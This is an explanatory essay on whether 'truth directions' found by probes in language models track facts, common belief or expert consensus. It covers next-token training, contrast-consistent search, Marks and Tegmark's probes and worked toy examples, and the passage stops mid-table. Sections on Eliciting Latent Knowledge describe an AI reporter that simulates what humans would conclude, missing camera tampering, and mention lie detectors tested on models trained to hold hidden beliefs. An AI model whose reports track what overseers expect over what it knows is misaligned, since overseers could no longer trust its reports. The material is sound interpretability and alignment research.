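# Do text-trained language models encode the world or human beliefs about it?

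## The question and the terms needed to ask it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Nearly everything a model learns about geography, medicine or history comes from sentences that people wrote, and people write what they believe, whether or not it is true. Researchers have found that the numbers a model computes internally tend to differ between true and false sentences. They have not settled whether this difference tracks the facts, common opinion, the views of experts, or what the writer of a given passage would say. On most sentences that anyone would think to test, all of these agree.

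### Training on the next word

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains next-token prediction with the fragment "New Orleans is in". Software splits the text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a long series of computing stages called layers. In each layer, information moves from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network transforms each token's list separately. The model uses the last token's list in the last layer to compute a probability for each possible next token. "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one.

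Training sets the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that govern all these computations. Developers take a passage from the training corpus (the body of text from which the model learns), feed in the beginning, and compare the prediction with the word that really follows. An automatic procedure then shifts the parameters slightly, so that the same beginning would give that word a higher probability next time. Over the whole corpus, this lowers the average of

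−log p(next token | all tokens before it).

That formula has no term for truth. A sentence saying that the Sun circles the Earth affects the parameters just as a sentence from an astronomy textbook does. Most chatbots then go through fine-tuning, in which people rate answers and training favours the highly rated ones, so human opinion enters a second time. A model could still keep track of facts. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the case with evolution, which selects for reproduction but has produced humans with a fair number of true beliefs.

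### Activations and probes

Activations are the lists of numbers that a network computes while it processes an input. The list for one token at one layer may have several thousand entries, and one can picture it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. To study a whole statement, researchers usually take the activations at its last token or closing full stop, because that position has received information from every earlier word.

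A probe is a small classifier or regression, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property from the activations. Building one for truth takes a stock of statements with labels, such as "The city of Paris is in France" (true) and "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" (false). The model processes each statement, the researcher records the activations x, and a fitting procedure looks for a list of weights w and a constant b such that

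score = w·x + b

comes out positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. The product w·x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The language model itself stays as it was; the fitting changes only w and b.

Statements with a score of exactly zero would lie on a flat boundary in the space of activations, and w is perpendicular to that boundary. When the boundary separates true statements from false ones, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies the direction of w as the "truth direction". There are several ways to find this direction. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses a simple one, which subtracts the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true statements.

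The term "truth direction" may be misleading. The fitting procedure is guided only by the labels, so it picks up whatever in the activations correlates with them. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research into the inner workings of neural networks, warn that probes detect correlations and recommend them only as a source of hypotheses. However, the structure does come from the language model's training, since Bao and colleagues got results close to chance when they fitted the same probes to a network with random parameters.

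### Why it matters: microscope AI

One reason to care about this question is a proposal that Evan Hubinger reported in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks, wanted an alternative to AI systems that act in the world on their own. Developers would train a model purely to predict some body of data. People would then inspect its internals to find out what it had learned, and do the acting themselves. This is called microscope AI, which Olah credited to Nick Cammarata in a comment under Hubinger's post. Olah's example was Google Translate. Someone who uses it as a tool asks for translations, but inspecting its internals would give them access to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the program.

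Olah himself thought it unlikely that microscopes could compete with systems that act. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post later, had a different doubt, because he knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from looking at the internals of Go programs. Programs stronger than the best humans had been freely available for a couple of years, and players had learned a lot from their moves. Sharkey and colleagues cite a better, more recent result in chess, where researchers extracted new concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to top grandmasters.

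AlphaZero, though, learned from games against itself. The rules of chess determined who won each game, so a pattern that helped the program win is a fact about chess, whatever human players think of it. Training on text has no equivalent check. Suppose a researcher finds a text-trained model's truth direction and applies the probe to an unsettled medical claim. If the direction tracks the facts, the score is evidence about medicine. If it tracks expert consensus or common belief, the score is useful in the way a literature review or an opinion poll is, as a measure of what people think about the claim.

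### What a "truth" probe might be tracking

The candidates are easiest to keep apart on a single sentence. Take "Stress causes most stomach ulcers."

- Truth is whether the sentence matches the facts. This one does not: a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, and common painkillers account for most ulcers. Marks and Tegmark restrict the word to plain factual statements of this sort and leave out matters such as insincere compliments or obedience to an instruction to answer wrongly.
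- Common belief is what most people, or most writers in the training corpus, hold to be true. Plenty of people still blame stress.
- Expert consensus is what specialists at a given date hold to be true. In 1975 most doctors blamed stress and stomach acid; specialists today do not.
- Writer's belief is what the author or character implied by the passage would say is true. It changes with the surrounding text, so the same sentence gets one value in a 1960s novel about an overworked executive and another in a current textbook.
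- Text probability is how likely the model finds the string of words, whether or not the statement is true.

Researchers can separate a statement's probability as text from its truth fairly easily, largely by adding the word "not". Given "The city of Paris is not in", the model that Marks and Tegmark studied ranked "France" as the most probable country, which makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and log probability was 0.85 across their plain statements about cities and −0.63 across the negated versions.

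Probes meant to detect truth can also pick up other properties. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes on early layers respond mainly to whether a sentence is affirmative or negative, and *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood. Herrmann and Levinstein add compound properties, such as "true and easily verifiable online" and "true and believed by most Westerners". A probe that tracked either of these would score very well on any list of settled facts.

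### The model's own belief

None of these properties is what the model itself believes, if it believes anything. Truth relates a sentence to the world, and common belief relates it to a population. A belief of the model's would be a state of the model, and it could be wrong about both the world and the population. Text probability does depend on the model, but a model can assign a sentence high probability as text without believing it, as the Paris case illustrates.

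Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for calling an internal state belief-like, all of them matters of degree. Accuracy means that the values a probe decodes are mostly correct on subjects where the model should be able to answer correctly. Coherence means that a high value for "Paris is in France" goes with a low value for its negation, and that rewording the sentence changes its value little. Uniformity means that the same decoding method works for every subject, including cities and numbers. Use means that the model draws on the state when it produces text, which researchers can test by altering the activations and checking whether the output changes as expected.

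These requirements are sensible, but they do not distinguish truth from common belief. A network that had only absorbed common opinion could do well on all four, because common opinion is reasonably consistent and mostly accurate on the subjects that testers pick. Measuring a model's beliefs is also hard in practice. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on models deliberately trained to hold hidden beliefs and concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

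### A worked example

We can sort statements by whether they are true and by whether most people believe them. The popular story that goldfish forget everything within seconds is false, since fish in experiments have remembered their training for months. We will assume for this example that most people believe the story.

| | Most people believe it | Most people do not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| True | The city of Paris is in France. | Goldfish can remember things for months. |
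| False | Goldfish forget everything within seconds. | The city of Denver is in Vietnam. |

The two goldfish sentences are divergent statements, meaning that truth and a form of belief differ on them. A test can therefore use them to distinguish truth from that form of belief. The two match on the Paris and Denver sentences.

Suppose a model's activations for each statement are just two numbers, t and b. The first, t, is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The probe's constant is zero in this example, so b stands for belief instead, and is +1 if most people believe the statement and −1 if they do not. A probe is then a pair of weights, (w_t, w_b), and its score is w_t·t + w_b·b. The weights (1, 0) give a pure truth probe, (0, 1) a pure belief probe, and (0.5, 0.5) an even mixture.

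| Statement | t | b | Score with (1, 0) | Score with (0, 1) | Score with (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Denver is in Vietnam | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Goldfish remember for months | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Goldfish forget within seconds | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

On the Paris and Denver sentences, the three probes are all correct and give the same score as one another for each sentence. On both goldfish sentences, the truth probe is right, the belief probe is wrong, and the mixture scores zero, which doesn't classify the sentence as either true or false.

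When truth and belief agree, b equals t, and the score becomes (w_t + w_b)·t. Any pair of weights with a positive sum then classifies every statement correctly, even (2, −1), which lowers a statement's score when people believe it. When truth and belief disagree, b equals −t, and the score becomes (w_t − w_b)·t. Agreed facts therefore test only the sum of the weights. The difference between the weights, which separates a truth probe from a belief probe, can be tested only on statements where truth and belief disagree. Adding ten thousand more capital cities to the test does not help, because each one repeats one of the same two combinations of t and b.

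Fitting a probe on agreed facts does not favour truth over belief, even though this toy model has a separate truth coordinate. The average true statement sits at (1, 1) and the average false one at (−1, −1). Marks and Tegmark's method subtracts the second from the first, which gives (2, 2), the same direction as the even mixture of truth and belief. Bao and colleagues think real probes probably also capture an overlap of widely accepted belief and objective fact. Marks and Tegmark likewise say that their uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from "commonly believed".

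A few divergent statements in the test set change little. If 2 in 100 are divergent, the pure belief probe still scores 98 percent, and a two-point gap is easy to attribute to noise. Errors in the labels make the problem worse. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this problem using an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a room monitored by a camera. People train a "reporter" to answer questions about what is really happening in the room. One possible reporter, the direct translator, puts the AI's own information into human terms. Another, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the video would conclude. Both reporters fit the training answers equally well as long as the people supplying those answers make no mistakes. Once they do, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

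Real models are more complicated than the two-coordinate case. A model's activations may contain no truth coordinate separate from belief, in which case no choice of weights will recover one. Or the model may never have learned the fact about goldfish, in which case a wrong score reflects ignorance and is little evidence of which property the probe tracks. Even with these complications, high accuracy on statements where truth and belief agree cannot settle the question, because a truth probe, a belief probe and any blend of the two would all achieve it.

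Better test statements are hard to find because researchers need labels they can trust. Herrmann and Levinstein note that this rules out most of philosophy and economics, along with claims such as that most people will not benefit from multivitamins. Confident labels are easiest to find where everybody agrees. Each rival also needs its own divergent statements. Researchers can use negations for text probability, popular errors for common belief, and passages whose author is wrong for writer's belief. Expert consensus is the hardest case, since a researcher today usually has no better authority than today's experts. One solution is to take a vintage model, a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date, and test it on claims that the specialists of its period got wrong.

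## What predicting text rewards in theory

A text-trained model will represent the facts only if training rewards doing so. The training objective has no term for truth, but representing the facts might still help the model predict what people write.

### The best possible predictor

Take the beginning of a sentence, c, and suppose that writers continue it with the word w in a fraction P(w | c) of cases. A model gives that word the probability q(w | c). Its average loss on this beginning is

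−Σ P(w | c) log q(w | c) = H(P) + KL(P‖q),

where the sum runs over all possible next words. H(P), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the writers are, and no model can reduce it without more context. KL(P‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the model's probabilities equal the writers' frequencies and positive otherwise. The best possible predictor therefore reproduces the distribution of what writers write in that context. For this reason *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) advises against the phrase "predict the next best word". Choosing a word from that distribution is a separate step.

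Suppose a corpus has 100 passages that begin "Most stomach ulcers come from", of which 70 continue with "stress" and 30 with "bacteria". A model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 nats (natural-log units). A model that gives "bacteria" 0.99 and "stress" 0.01 is right about medicine, but its average loss is 3.23 nats because its loss on each of the 70 "stress" passages is 4.6. Training would lower its probability for the correct answer from 0.99 to 0.3, the share of passages that give that answer. Lopez-Paz (2026) concludes in *Against All Likelihood* that likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. Unlikely things do happen, and a false sentence becomes probable if it is repeated often enough.

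The split depends on the context. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) assumes that every document has a hidden context that shifts the probabilities of the next word. If the 70 "stress" passages came from magazines and the other 30 from recent textbooks, a model that recognised the source could cut its loss from 0.61 to almost nothing, while knowing what causes ulcers would not help it.

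The formula covers only training before fine-tuning. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) warns against treating next-token prediction as a complete account of the finished systems.

### From the world to the page

A fact about the world usually reaches a corpus after someone observes it, forms a belief about it, and writes that belief down. For example, a pathologist sees a bacterium in a sample of stomach lining, comes to believe that it causes ulcers, and writes a paper. A language model trained on that paper receives only its text.

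Modelling the writer's belief lowers the loss wherever writers disagree, since the belief largely decides which of the competing sentences comes next. The facts are less useful. If the words depend on the world only through the writer's belief, a predictor that already had the belief exactly right would gain nothing more from the facts. A general result about such chains, the data-processing inequality, gives

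I(world; text) ≤ I(belief; text),

where I(x; text) is the amount by which knowing x lowers the best achievable loss on the text. The facts can never be worth more to the predictor than the belief.

In practice a predictor has to infer what the writer believes, and the facts help with that when they influence the belief. Someone describing their home town probably puts the river on the correct side of the church, so an accurate map helps to predict the description. But people who repeat the goldfish story would write that goldfish remember things for "seconds" whatever the experiments found, so the facts about goldfish memory don't help to predict what they write.

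Some mistakes depend on the facts. A pupil who forgets to carry will write that 47 + 38 is 75, and predicting that answer requires adding each column correctly as well as knowing the pupil's habit. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues more generally in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that GPT models, OpenAI's series of language models, learn to predict human errors, and that an actress who correctly guesses which errors someone will make need not be prone to them herself.

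Other text depends very little on what the writer believes. The beliefs of the person who fills in a weather station's log don't affect tomorrow's temperature, so a model of the atmosphere directly helps predict the next entry. The loss still compares the prediction with the recorded temperature, not the actual one, so if the thermometer reads two degrees high, adding two degrees makes the prediction better.

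A model may also gain by keeping track of something like truth across a whole passage. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, assume that true statements tend to appear alongside true ones and false statements alongside false ones. Each example in their simplified corpus contains two statements, such as a country's capital and a politician's nationality. With probability ρ both are correct; otherwise a random answer replaces each one. A model that can tell from the first statement which kind of example it has knows whether to rely on its memory for the second. When there are very many possible answers, this lowers the loss on the second answer by

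H₂(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

The gain peaks at 0.69 nats when half of the examples are correct and falls to 0.06 when 99 percent are correct. Small networks trained on such examples developed a direction separating correct examples from incorrect ones, even at 99 percent.

The incentive may be weak in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues examined news articles in which annotators had labelled every event. Two events from the same article were both "certain-false" about twice as often as expected by chance, but only 2 percent of events carried that label. The label also marks events that the article presents as not having happened, rather than errors by the writer.

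A bigger problem is that the resulting direction may not track the facts, because "truth" in the simplified corpus means the answer that occurs most often for a given subject. In a corpus from 1975, the same mechanism would put the correct claim that bacteria cause ulcers on the false side.

### Can prediction demand more than the authors knew?

Yudkowsky's essay makes the case that predicting text can require more intelligence than writing it. He cites Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, for the idea that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes that produced it. To get from there to a model that represents facts its authors did not know, one needs four premises:

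1. The objective goes on rewarding better prediction beyond the abilities of the people who wrote the text.
2. Some text depends on facts that its authors could not have worked out beforehand.
3. The best way to predict such text is to represent those facts.
4. Training finds that way.

The prediction objective can reward abilities beyond human level. Yudkowsky imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The page's author only had to multiply, but predicting the primes from their product requires factoring it, which is much harder. Commenters objected that his title describes what the models are, while his argument covers only the task they train on. Yudkowsky endorsed the more modest claim that optimising a system for the task does not guarantee that it ends up only as competent as a human.

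Some text depends on facts that nobody knew beforehand. Yudkowsky's examples are the results sections of scientific papers and news stories about events that nobody could have predicted. But scientists already believe their results when they write, and the predictor has to predict the results as they report them. If journals prefer positive findings, a predictor does better by predicting them more often than experiments produce them. An important result also tends to appear in many other documents, so a model can often predict the results section from memory.

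It is less clear that representing the facts behind such text is the best way to predict it. Lopez-Paz describes a network that reaches zero loss on adding three-digit binary numbers but fails on four-digit ones, probably because it stored a table of sums and never learned to carry. He also quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick's observation that Newton's theory is false but still predicts well wherever it approximates relativity. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proves that optimal prediction needs only a "predictive sufficient statistic", a summary of the preceding text that keeps everything relevant to predicting the next token. A model can therefore use the same summary for two states of the world if people would write the same things in both.

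Training may not produce a representation of a fact even when that representation would improve the model's predictions. Yudkowsky accepts that GPT will not factor large numbers, even though that would improve its predictions. A model also has limited capacity, and a fact that helps with only a few dozen sentences in a corpus of trillions of words barely changes the average loss.

The argument is therefore strongest for facts that affect a lot of text in many ways and are easier to represent than the text is to memorise. The layout of cities and the rules of arithmetic fit that description, but the memory of goldfish probably doesn't.

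### Language models as cultural technologies

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023), the psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues draw a more sceptical conclusion from the same objective. They distinguish seeking truth from transmitting what others think. People use perception, causal inference and scientific theories to reconstruct the outside world, and new evidence can overturn the results. Transmission passes ideas from one person to another whether or not they fit the world. Children do both, and sometimes copy even the steps of an adult's action that achieve nothing. Yiu and colleagues class language models with writing, print and libraries as technologies of transmission, and find nothing in the training objective that serves the same function as perception or causal inference.

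They tested the idea with problems such as drawing a circle without a compass. The options were a ruler, which people associate with compasses, a round-bottomed teapot, which would work, and a stove. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85 percent of the time, GPT-4 76 percent, and OpenAI's older text-davinci-003 only 9 percent. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these. Both GPT-4 and text-davinci-003 were first trained to predict the next word, so the jump from 9 to 76 percent suggests that the low scores had more to do with particular models than with next-word prediction.

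In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare the models to market prices, which condense information from many buyers and sellers into a single number. They write that large models "have no conception of truth and falsity", but expect them to help find patterns in text that no individual has noticed. These claims are compatible. A price can reflect a failed harvest that most buyers have not heard about, even though a market has no concept of a harvest. Similarly, a model could hold information that no single writer had without containing anything that distinguishes what is true from what people widely believe.

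In *AI as social technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that training a statistical model for good average performance means accepting worse performance in rare situations. Facts that only a few writers know are rare in this sense.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, defends prediction in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* by appealing to predictive coding, a neuroscientific theory that brains also learn by constantly predicting their next sensory input and acquire a model of the world in the process. This is a good reply to the claim that prediction can only produce copying, but a weaker one to Gopnik, because a brain's input comes from the world, while most of a language model's input has passed through somebody's beliefs.

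### Pooling the errors of many writers

One way for a model to be right more often than its writers is to combine them. Suppose that 101 writers answer a yes-or-no question independently, and that each has probability p of being right. The majority is right with probability

Σ C(101, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to k = 101,

where C(101, k) counts the ways of choosing which k writers are right. With p = 0.6 this comes to about 98 percent. With p = 0.3, as might happen when a misconception has spread among the writers, the majority is right about once in 100,000 times. Pooling removes scattered errors and keeps shared ones, and Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, reports a broadly similar asymmetry in models trained on contradictory solutions to mathematical problems.

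Next-word training does not by itself select the majority answer. If 60 percent of writers give the right answer and 40 percent give a wrong one, a model that learns this split and samples from it will be right 60 percent of the time. Pooling the writers' answers improves accuracy when someone takes the model's most probable answer, or if the model represents the majority view internally.

In practice, shared misconceptions affect some questions and not others. Suppose that a misconception affects one question in ten, and that each writer is right 60 percent of the time on the other nine. The majority of 101 writers then gets about 88 percent of all questions right, and adding more writers can't raise this above 90 percent. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, show that jurors who share one body of evidence are not independent, so enlarging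 the jury need not bring the verdict closer to certainty. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, describe a general tension between voters' independence and their competence. For instance, writers often become competent by reading the same good sources, and so share any errors in them.

A truth direction that came from pooling many writers' claims would do very well on ordinary facts, and better than most of the people who wrote the corpus. It would still track common belief, with individual writers' errors averaged out.

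Lopez-Paz suggests judging truth by invariance instead, that is, by whether a statement still holds when the relevant conditions change. Magazines and textbooks of 1975 agreed that stress caused ulcers, but tissue samples and later trials of antibiotics pointed to bacteria. A model could in principle detect such a conflict between kinds of text, but the next-word loss rewards it for resolving the conflict only if that helps to predict more text.

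### The direct translator and the human simulator

Even if a model represents both the facts and what people believe, someone reading its activations may extract the wrong one. Christiano and colleagues explore this problem with their imaginary AI that guards a diamond. Its predictor takes in camera footage and a planned series of actions, and predicts the footage that will follow. They suppose it uses a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. To predict that a thief will fool the camera, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in the net. The people who train the reporter have their own Bayes net, with different variables.

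The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into those of the human net. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the point that holds the diamond and checks whether it lies inside the vault. The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and runs them through the human net, so it never uses the predictor's variable for tampering. When a thief leaves a convincing fake in front of the camera, the direct translator reports a theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

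People can supply reliable training answers only for situations they understand. The two reporters agree in those situations, and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious reason why training would find one rather than the other. One proposed remedy was to favour reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains that this can fail because a reporter can use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a situation that fits the footage. When simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating, this trick is also simpler and faster than translating.

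The problem may be worse with language models. The vault's predictor forecasts footage, so only the reporter would have to simulate a human. A language model predicts what people write, so it has probably already computed something close to what a person would say, and a probe fitted to human labels could just detect that.

### Burns's hypotheses and Christiano's reply

Collin Burns addressed the question for language models in a 2022 post accompanying a paper on contrast-consistent search, a method for finding truth-like directions in a model's activations without labels. He guessed that the models of the time represented roughly what a human would say is true, and no other truth-like property. He predicted that models with superhuman knowledge would also represent what they themselves hold true.

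Suppose a prompt contains several questions that no human can answer, each followed by the correct answer, and then a new question of the same kind. Burns argued that a good predictor with the relevant knowledge should continue with another correct answer. Inferring whether a speaker's statements are true would then help the model predict the text, much as inferring a passage's sentiment does. However, human writing contains hardly any correct answers to questions that no human can answer, so ordinary training gives a model few examples of this kind. Burns acknowledged that people might have to adapt the prompt or the training.

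He also expected a model to keep only a few truth-like features. A model may often benefit from representing whether a statement is true and whether people would accept it, but seldom from representing whether Bill Gates would. He proposed telling truth and human opinion apart with questions that no human can answer. A feature for human opinion should come out near 50–50 on these questions, while a feature for the model's own belief should give a confident answer.

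This test assumes that people are unsure when they do not know the answer, but they are often confident and wrong. Most doctors in 1975 would have confidently given a wrong answer to a question about ulcers, and a feature that represents human opinion would have indicated the same confidence. The test works better on questions people have no opinion about, such as whether an unpublished measurement came out above or below some value.

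Burns also worried that a model might have superhuman knowledge without connecting it to language. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, for example, has concepts not tied to any words.

Paul Christiano shared this worry in a comment. He agreed that a capable model would continue a run of correct answers, and even that it would represent truth in some sense, but he cared about how simple that representation would be. If truth corresponds to a direction in the activations, answering honestly is much simpler than almost any way of cheating, and researchers should be able to extract that direction fairly easily. Christiano saw less reason to expect the model to represent the truth of ordinary-language claims so simply where it understands things that humans do not. It might then be simpler to use the model's knowledge to produce whatever answer minimises the loss. He still gave Burns's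 hypothesis better than even odds, at least for some time past human level. Burns put it at 75 to 80 percent, with most of that probability depending on being allowed to adapt the model.

Simplicity helps rule out elaborate cheating, but it does not help choose between a direction for truth and one for common belief. If a model has both, a linear probe can read either equally easily.

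## Probes trained on facts everyone agrees on

Most experiments on truth directions use statements that nobody disputes, such as "Paris is in France." These experiments cannot distinguish a probe that detects truth from one that detects what people believe, but they can rule out simpler explanations, such as that the probe responds to particular words, a single topic or how probable the text is. The first results came from models now several generations old, and work from 2025 and 2026 has revised some of the conclusions.

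### Contrast-consistent search

A probe fitted to labels can learn the labelers' mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this by fitting a probe without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite values.

The method starts with yes-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?" Each question becomes a contrast pair, with one version answered "Yes" (x⁺) and the other answered "No" (x⁻). The researchers run the model on both versions and record the activations at the last token. They then subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. Otherwise a probe could just detect whether the text ends with "Yes" or "No".

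The probe converts each set of activations into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the answer is true. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the two numbers for a pair, the fitting procedure minimises the average over all pairs of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + (min{p⁺, p⁻})².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 every time, so the second term, the confidence loss, pushes the smaller of the two probabilities towards zero. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give a total loss of 0.25, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.05, and scores of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001.

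To answer a new question, Burns and colleagues average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and count a result above 0.5 as a yes. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", because a probe that reverses every answer is just as consistent and confident. The researchers scored both readings against the correct answers and kept the more accurate one, so the accuracy they report cannot fall below 50 percent.

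"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" compared CCS with zero-shot answering, where the model picks the more probable answer without seeing any examples, on six models and ten datasets. The averages leave out one model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, zero-shot answering 67.2 percent, and a probe fitted with labels 83.7 percent. The accuracy of CCS varied with the wording of the prompt only about half as much as the accuracy of zero-shot answering did.

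In a second experiment, Burns and colleagues put several wrongly answered questions before each new question. This had little effect on most of the models, but the zero-shot accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. CCS stayed accurate on UnifiedQA (82.1 percent before, 83.8 after). The direction CCS found therefore carried information that the model's answers did not, although this evidence comes from only one model.

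CCS does not separate truth from human opinion. Some of the ten datasets contain questions about whether a film review is positive or which ending suits a story, and the correct answers are themselves human judgements. The loss also does not favour truth over common belief. For the false but popular claim that goldfish forget everything within seconds and its negation, a truth probe would give 0 and 1, a belief probe would give 1 and 0, and both would have zero loss.

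### Levinstein and Herrmann's tests

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) make this objection in general form in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. For any property P, the probability that a sentence is true and has P plus the probability that it is false or lacks P equals 1. Coherence therefore cannot distinguish truth from, say, "true and commonly believed".

They also found that CCS failed in practice when they applied it to Meta's LLaMA 30B with simpler pairs of a plain sentence and the same sentence with "not". The probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy stayed between 50 and 57 percent. At the last layer, the average score was 0.97 for plain sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, so the probe had mostly learned to detect negation. Subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent this, but these scores come from a probe with a small hidden layer, which can tell two groups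 apart even when their averages coincide. A strictly linear probe might not have failed in the same way.

Probes trained with labels had a similar problem. Levinstein and Herrmann trained small neural networks on true and false statements about subjects such as animals, companies and chemical elements, leaving out one subject at a time for testing. Accuracy on the omitted subject ranged from 69 to 97 percent. They then tested the probes on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". At one layer, accuracy was 81 percent on plain scientific statements and 37 percent on negated ones. Adding the plain versions of the test sentences to the training data, along with 550 negated sentences about companies, raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements only to 60 percent.

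A probe that scores well below chance has picked up something that accompanies truth in plain sentences and falsehood in negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to an image classifier that was trained only on cows on grass and camels on sand, and so calls a cow on a beach a camel. More varied training data can remove a particular confusion of this kind, but it can't separate truth from properties such as "accepted by the scientific community", which match truth on nearly every sentence that people can label with confidence.

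Mistaken labels favour a probe that tracks belief, and they are also a practical risk. One dataset that Levinstein and Herrmann used includes the claim that humans have five senses, which they describe as not unambiguously true.

### The Geometry of Truth

Marks and Tegmark responded to the failures on negation by using cleaner data and larger models. Each of their main datasets follows one template. One dataset covers which country a city is in, another covers the meanings of Spanish words, and two compare numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, as in "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four". Others contain negated versions of the city and translation statements, or pairs of city statements joined with "and" or "or". For the false city statements, they drew wrong countries in the same proportions as the right ones, so a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other.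 They added three messier datasets from earlier work as harder tests.

To choose where to fit their probes, they used a prompt with two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one position and layer at a time. Copying the activations at the end of the statement shifted the model's answer towards "TRUE", so they fitted their probes at its closing full stop.

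The direction θ of Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probe is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones, as in the goldfish example. The usual alternative, logistic regression, fits the boundary that best separates the two groups. If an unrelated property varies along a direction that is not perpendicular to truth, logistic regression tilts the boundary to reduce the interference, and the resulting direction no longer points along truth. Marks and Tegmark make a similar correction when they test their probe on the dataset it came from. They score a statement with activation x as θ·Σ⁻¹x, where the matrix Σ describes how activations vary within each group. On other datasets they use θ·x.

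### Separating truth from text probability

On the Spanish translations, the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B gave it was 0.95. A probe that detected probable text would therefore look like an excellent truth probe. Negation reverses the relationship, as in the Paris example. The correlation was −0.89 on negated translations and −0.63 on negated city statements.

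Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text probability. They had LLaMA-13B write 10,000 passages of nonfactual text and ended each with either the most probable next token or the hundredth most probable. Probes trained to tell these apart did well on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability are negatively correlated. But a probe trained on plain and negated city statements classified nearly all the negated translations correctly, so text probability cannot explain its accuracy.

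It matters that the training data included both plain and negated statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that models represent close association, as between Beijing and China, which accompanies truth in plain statements and falsehood in negated ones. We can add this to the earlier example with the coordinates t for truth and b for common belief. Let a be +1 when the city and the country are closely associated and −1 when they are not. In the order (t, a, b), the statements sit at these points:

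| | Plain | With "not" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| False | (−1, −1, −1) | (−1, 1, −1) | (−1, 0, −1) |

The difference between the averages is (2, 0, 2). The direction has no association component but keeps the full belief component, because "not" reverses what people believe along with what is true. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge this limit and say it also applies to "verifiable" and to what educated people believe.

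### Transfer between topics

If a probe trained on one topic works on another, it has detected something the topics share. How much this shows depends on how well the wording alone predicts the answer. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured this by training ordinary classifiers on counts of short strings of letters and words, without any language model. On most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, these classifiers did little better than guessing. On the two number datasets they reached 99 and 97 percent, because the number words and their order determine the answer. High accuracy within those two datasets is therefore little evidence that a probe detects anything beyond wording.

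Transfer to a new topic is a better test, because wording cues learned on one topic rarely help on another. The table compares the percent accuracy of Garg's wording-only classifiers and Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probes.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
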